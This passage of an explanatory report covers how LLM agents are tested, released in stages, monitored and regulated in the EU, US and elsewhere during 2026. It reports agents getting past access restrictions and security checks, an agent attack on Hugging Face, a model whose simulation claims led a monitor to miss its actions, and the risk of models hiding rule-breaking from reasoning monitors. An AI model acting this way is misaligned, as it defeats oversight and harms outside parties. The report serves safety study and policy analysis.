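Ten per cent is a weak guarantee for a product with a million users. The result also depends on how finely testers divide failures into kinds, since they stop finding new kinds sooner when the categories are broad. Li and colleagues treated any session with a high overall success score as free of failures, so they might have missed cases where an agent did its job well by breaking a rule. Still, the method gives testers a number that two firms could compare, rather than a feeling that testing has gone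 on long enough.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like actual use by running a new model on past conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) describes how this method can estimate the rate of each kind of misbehaviour before release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at data from actual use, so they could not adjust the method to fit the results.

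Williams and colleagues report that when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. According to the blog post *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors reached a factor of about ten. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. That is accurate enough to reveal a large increase, but perhaps not to decide whether a serious failure is acceptably rare.

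Models suspected a test about as often in these replays as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. This is probably the method's biggest advantage. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't use its private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats could also give useful estimates.

The method can miss failures that are very rare or that depend on new abilities. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had gone to one model without a failure, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below about one in 430,000. Long agent runs are also harder to replay than chats. If the new model opens a different file at step 3, the old record doesn't contain that file's contents, so OpenAI has to simulate them. People may also ask the new model to work all night, and the old records won't cover such long tasks if people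 used the previous model for ten-minute jobs.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Since tests can't reveal every rare failure, a developer can also release an agent in stages, giving it to a few users first, watching it closely, and expanding access if nothing goes wrong. Tests before release are still worthwhile, and they were enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra.

Suppose an agent causes a serious incident once in 23,500 runs. A pilot of 10,000 runs has about a 35% chance of revealing the problem. If the developer then expands to 100,000 runs, it should expect about four incidents and will almost certainly see at least one. Four incidents are still bad for the people affected, but going straight to a million runs a day would cause about 43 every day. Expanding in stages helps only if the developer notices incidents quickly. At a million runs a day, a developer that took three months to notice would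 have allowed about 3,800 incidents.

Firms can also expand an agent's access by adding permissions in stages. In TechTarget's *AI agent security*, Randall Hunt of the consultancy Caylent recommends that firms start with agents that can only read data, then allow narrow changes with limits on their size and number, and keep human approval for actions such as moving money or deleting data. He also suggests recording failed attempts, since these can reveal that an agent is testing its boundaries before it gets past one. However, a period without incidents at one stage is weaker evidence about the next, because an agent that could not delete files, for example, had no chance to delete the wrong one.

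#### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited release of a model exposed problems that OpenAI's tests had missed. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited group of its staff use it under monitoring.

Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, it was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with instructions to post the results only on OpenAI's internal chat. The contest's own instructions were to submit publicly, and the model followed those instead. After about an hour of trying, it got past the restrictions on outside access and published its work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the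 submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries credited it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked it, the model got around the check and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI's controls at the time checked actions one at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence of steps that each looked acceptable.

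The existing tests had been designed for models that worked for shorter periods. A model that stops after ten minutes will pass a test of whether it bypasses a barrier, but a more persistent model might also pass if the test ends after ten minutes. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, which short tests would rarely reveal.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had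 not timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards over the following weeks. This is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of runs, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper limit on the rate of evasion. Its staff may also notice and report odd behaviour more readily than customers would. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were running in evaluations, so close monitoring of staff use offered no protection.

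#### Whether monitors and agents fail together

Staged release relies heavily on monitors. The failure rates of an agent and its monitor can be multiplied only if their mistakes are independent, an assumption that Butler and Finelli questioned for separately written programs. If the mistakes are independent, and an agent does something harmful in one run in 10,000 while its monitor misses one harmful run in 100, undetected harm should occur in only one run in a million.

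Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning after a run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's claims to be in a simulation led it to classify them as causing no real harm. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because in another incident the same monitor relied on the model's admission of harm and would probably have missed the attack without it.

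Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run when an agent tries to leave its test environment, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an unreleased research model's, possibly because that model's attack looked more like a normal hacking exercise. To estimate how well such a monitor will protect users, a developer needs to test it on runs in which the agent has already found a plausible excuse for its actions.

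## What regulators asked for, and where their rules assume testing in advance

Most product-safety requirements apply before a product is used. A lift manufacturer, for example, describes the lift, tests it against a published standard and takes responsibility for the result, then reports any serious accidents afterwards. This works fairly well because a lift changes little after testing and its serious failures are easy to notice.

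An LLM agent makes every part of this harder. The refund agent from the earlier sections becomes a different system when its supplier replaces the model. No published standard defines a good refund decision for every message a customer might write. If the agent pays the wrong people, the fault may lie with the developer that trained the model, the firm that built the agent or the shop that set its permissions. The shop may also take months to notice, as several developers did in 2026.

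The European Union passed its AI law before agents became common and has since tried to apply it to them. US federal agencies have mostly published voluntary advice, while some states have passed laws.

### Which EU rules apply to an agent

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission, which enforces part of the Act, says in its guidance that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them. An agent can therefore come under two sets of rules, one for the underlying model and one for the finished system.

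The EU AI Act's rules for AI models apply to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They are strictest for the most capable models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through the EU market or society. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this, and regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Code requires every such developer to examine the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The developer must test both how the model answers single questions and how it behaves as part of an agent, with tools and over a sequence of actions. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer must leave a margin for what the tests could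 have missed. It must also keep monitoring the model after release.

The system rules are more demanding, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the courts. A refund agent probably wouldn't be high-risk. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because it has no single intended use. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, such an agent counts as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other materials show that people could foreseeably use the agent in those ways.

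The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for AI models since 2 August 2026. In June, EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to slides from the Council of the EU, no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so some related duties elsewhere in the Act are in force but do not yet bind anyone. The Commission can therefore question OpenAI about its latest model, but no authority can yet enforce the high-risk rules against a company that uses an agent built on that model to mark exams.

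Different authorities also supervise agents built on the same model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises the models themselves, systems made by the same company as the model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the rest. The AI Office would thus supervise OpenAI's Codex, while a national authority would supervise another company's coding agent built on the same model. If a new version of the model made both agents worse at reporting their mistakes, both authorities might have to act to fix the problem.

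Under the Act, a firm that changes the purpose of a general-purpose agent in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then give the firm documentation, a description of known failures and enough technical access to test the system, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. In that case, a small firm could be responsible for an agent without being able to examine its most important part.

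### The trouble with measuring accuracy

Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 of the Act will require these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers will have to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

This suits an image-recognition program, because its maker can compare its answers with labels that people have already given the pictures. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) contrasts this with an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. Two sensible officials might rank the same applicants differently. With no correct ranking to test against, an accuracy score would mostly measure how often the agent agreed with whoever wrote the test.

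Gardhouse and Oueslati think robustness, a system's ability to cope with faults and unexpected conditions, is a more useful requirement. But they consider the Act's version too narrow because it concentrates on technical measures such as backups. A backup server doesn't help much if an agent's objective gradually shifts during a long task, or if its weaknesses appear only after weeks of dealing with real people.

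Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment which shows that a good result in one setting, even if honestly certified, may mean little in another. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The new system then did badly in a trial at the Wall Street Journal, where it ordered live fish, gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000.

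The criticism is strongest for open-ended work. For a narrower task such as refunds, a firm could measure an agent's accuracy reasonably well by checking whether it paid the right customers the right amounts. The criticism also understates how flexible Article 15 is. The article doesn't fix a measure of accuracy, and it mentions backups only as something that "may" provide robustness, so a technical standard could also require long trials with real users. But in May 2026 the committee responsible for those standards had not finished them, and Gardhouse and Oueslati were still urging the Commission to make sure they covered agents.

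Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, which is hard to achieve if the supplier replaces the model several times a year. Gardhouse and Oueslati have a similar concern about Article 14, which requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system. Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. If somebody stops an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, the company may be worse off than if the agent had finished.

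### One system and one event

Article 73 of the Act will require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance on this duty fits only incidents with one faulty system and one event.

They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing programs began reacting to one another and prices rose without anyone arranging it. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", automated trading systems reacted to each other so quickly that shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. This can happen without any single program malfunctioning, so each company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The draft would also be hard to apply to the 2025 spying operation that used Claude Code, because the attackers divided their work into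 tasks that looked harmless individually.

All the agents in the Hugging Face attack belonged to OpenAI, so it would have been obvious who should report it. But about 700 agents took part over three days, and guidance written for single events wouldn't have helped OpenAI decide when an incident had begun or how many incidents had occurred.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to have a way to report incidents. In August the European Commission opened a tool for complaints about suspected breaches of the Act (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). This partly meets the request, but an outsider who sees an agent cause damage may not know whether anyone has broken the law.

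Their article appeared in January, when Article 73 was due to take effect in August. It has since been postponed, which gives the Commission more time to improve the guidance. Developers of large models must already report incidents to the EU immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their summer incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

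### Whether the Act covers testing

The worst break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and the Act has an exemption for research, testing and development. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules therefore leave Europeans unprotected while developers test their models. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

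A Commission official described a slightly narrower position in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test.

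Under either version of the Commission's view, enforcement depends on an escape that affects the EU, so a developer that tested dangerous agents carelessly would face no action under the Act if no such escape happened. The Commission compares an escaped agent to a virus that escapes from a laboratory, but laws on dangerous viruses usually set requirements for the laboratory before any escape. If the comparison is right, it supports regulating how developers contain their tests, which is roughly what the lawmakers want.

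The Commission has nevertheless started asking about containment. In late August it sent developers of the most advanced models formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to Euronews, the two companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

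These requests are only a first step, and by sending them the Commission isn't accusing either company of breaking the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. A company with poor safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Virkkunen sees a clear risk that competition will lead companies to release products they haven't tested enough. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she adds that the models have become harder to assess, so evaluators need expertise and enough time. The Commission sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluators should assess the models.

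The AI Office may lack the staff for this. It employs about 125 people, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough. Agence Europe reported earlier that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Access can also be difficult. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and an official admitted to AFP that this could happen again.

Someone who suffers damage could also sue without waiting for a regulator. But the EU shelved a proposed law that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says it is now unclear who would be responsible if a developer sold a model to somebody else and the model then hacked a website.

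### The US definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The federal standards body, NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), issued them jointly with two security agencies, the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). Their document uses "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order directed federal bodies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov. The practices also apply to agents that aren't superhuman.

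The document defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. A control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, because the AI system is the source of the harm. The National Law Review points out that one event can be both if an agent breaks into somebody else's system.

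| Case | Does the definition seem to cover it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes. They got around the limits of their test, and nobody had told them to |
| An agent buys something with a stranger's cryptocurrency | Probably. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example, but a small purchase may not be significant |
| An agent sends the police a false tip | Possibly. Unauthorised contact with outsiders is another example, but the instructions did not forbid filling in forms |
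| Spies direct Claude Code to break into companies | No. The people operating the agent instructed it |
| An agent obeys hidden instructions on a web page and gives away a password | No. An attacker instructed it |
| An agent empties a live database that its user's settings identify as a test one | Doubtful. It may have stayed within the limits it had |

The agencies also count exploiting a weakness caused by human error as a possible control incident. In Anthropic's hacking tests, a misunderstanding had left agents connected to the internet. Under the US definition, that mistake wouldn't rule out a control incident if the agents took advantage of it.

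A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. An agent that finds a way out of its test environment but doesn't use it might be an example. Near-misses are worth collecting because they could reveal a weakness before it harms anyone outside the company.

### The ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages.

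| Stage | Practices | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Restrict each agent's access, rehearse for incidents, and assess the risks before starting |
| Detect | 3–4 | Watch the model, harness, computer and network, and look for weaknesses in the monitors |
| Respond | 5–6 | Stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from clean copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
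| Report | 8–10 | Tell affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public |

The advice on preparation assumes that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An operator should therefore let an agent reach only approved network addresses and be able to shut it down quickly. The operator can also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. An operator can take all these measures without knowing in advance which route the agent will try.

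Some checks still come before a run. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should work with outside auditors, try to defeat their own controls before using them, and begin only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. But the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, and one risk assessment can cover many runs. How strict this check is therefore depends heavily on the company's leaders, who may be under pressure to release a model before a competitor does.

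The advice on evidence fills several gaps that investigators met during 2026. Under the practices, organisations should keep records that an agent can't alter, including records of actions that the harness refused to carry out. People should confirm the main facts, and any AI model that checks them should come from a different family from the model under investigation. Investigators should also look for similar agents that may have been involved. Such a search could have helped OpenAI in May, when a team noticed messages between agents weeks before the attack.

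For incidents during training, the agencies recommend a "training-safe recovery", a repair that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Penalising a model whenever its written reasoning mentions breaking a rule could fail this standard, because the model could learn to break the rule without mentioning it. The developer's monitor would then appear to show an improvement.

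All ten practices are voluntary, but the law firm that wrote the National Law Review's summary expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. Insurers could ask about them, and a victim's lawyers could ask why a developer had ignored them. The document may influence companies more through contracts and lawsuits than through anything the agencies do.

#### Victims outside the laboratory

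The practices are mainly for the organisations that run agents, and an executive at the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar that this leaves out the organisations the agents harm. Hugging Face wasn't training or evaluating any of the agents that attacked it. The executive also thinks the monitoring advice neglects the accounts and access keys an agent uses to act. In an incident, the developer should cancel the stolen credentials it controls, but victims have to find and cancel their own.

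This criticism is partly unfair. The reporting practices ask developers to notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, even one that wasn't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with its investigators. The NSA has also published security guidance for organisations that use agents, with support from Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. But victims have no guarantee of being told quickly unless some other law requires it. The author's most useful suggestion is probably that organisations keep their own logs for longer and check an agent's account of its actions.

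#### NIST's plans for handling incidents

NIST is preparing broader guidance. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants, and it published the findings later that year as Internal Report 8621. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants expected agents to complicate established procedures. Security staff often contain an attack by disconnecting one computer, but an agent with access to ten services may keep acting through the other nine. An agent may also behave differently when investigators try to reproduce a failure.

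NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and may add a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Under the present approach, a refund agent that pays the wrong customers might not count as a security incident, because nobody has attacked it. The participants also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs as evidence and protecting the private information in them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that the plan has no deadlines.

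### What US law requires

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable.

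Outside auditors could still make a difference if they have enough access. METR was able to correct OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack because it had the agents' transcripts. An auditor who had seen only the company's written policies would probably have missed the weeks of warning signs.

Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

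California's law defines critical incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it is doubtful whether the law would have required a report. Most of the deletions and unwanted purchases of 2025 and 2026 would certainly not qualify. Excluding them is sensible if the state wants to avoid thousands of trivial reports, but it means the state won't learn much from ordinary failures.

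NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting, which is formal notice to a designated authority, from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge. The October practices could encourage that exchange for events too small to trigger a legal duty to report, including near-misses. A Senate bill would add a federal reporting duty, but only for the Pentagon's big AI suppliers, which would have to report a security incident within 72 hours.

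Older laws may matter more in the short term. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised on Bot Mutiny. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. Unlike the AI Act, a law against breaking into computers doesn't need an exemption for product testing, but a court may still have to decide whose intention counts when an agent breaks in.

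### Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, before the summer's incidents. The voluntary framework advises organisations that deploy agents to limit an agent's tools and access from the start, name the people responsible for it, test it before use and continue to monitor it afterwards. Limiting access should still help even if the tests turn out to be poor.

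Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) recommends assuming that incidents are inevitable, and planning to detect and contain them as well as prevent them. One reason it gives is that an organisation that can't tell how far a problem has spread may have to shut down far more of its systems than necessary.

The United Kingdom relies heavily on its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models with their developers' cooperation. The government's update on AI policy of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. In a test the institute ran in July, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people, so government testers need containment rules as well.

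### From approval towards monitoring

| Measure | Date | Binding? | Main evidence | Before or after release | Covers internal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Risk assessments, model evaluations, incident reports | Both | Disputed |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Accuracy figures, risk management, incident reports | Both, with most requirements before | Generally not |
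| US agencies' ten practices | October 2026 | No | Risk assessments, logs, incident and near-miss reports | Mainly before | Yes |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | Internal controls and outside audits | Not tied to release | Depends on the auditor's access |
| California and New York laws | January 2026 and January 2027 | Yes | Published safety plans, reports of grave incidents | Both | In part |
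| Singapore's framework | January 2026 | No | Tests, access limits, monitoring | Both | Not its main subject |
| UK testing of leading models | Continuing | No | The institute's own tests | Often before | With the developer's cooperation |

The newer documents put more weight on detecting and handling failures. The US practices and Japan's guidance both assume that some controls will fail, which is reasonable because agents are difficult to test completely. The EU's Code of Practice combines tests before release with monitoring afterwards.

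Regulators had hardly begun to require approval before release, so they haven't exactly replaced it with monitoring. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems come closest to a check before sale, but lawmakers postponed them before they had applied to any agent. In 2026, the company selling an ordinary business agent usually still decided whether to release it. The strongest new advice on monitoring is also voluntary.

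Monitoring also has to work without the controlled conditions of a test. After holding three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment and reviewing the research, NIST (2026) reported in March that there were gaps, open questions and repeated calls for more guidance. A regulator that relies on logs needs people who can interpret them, and the AI Office may not have enough. Some actions, such as publishing a password or paying a fraudster, cause harm before anyone reads a log. For these, a limit in the harness, tested beforehand, is more useful than a quick report afterwards.

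When a developer must report a problem also depends on how quickly it notices the problem, because the deadline usually runs from discovery. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. Under a 72-hour rule that covered such cases, it could have reported the tip 75 days after the event and still met the deadline.
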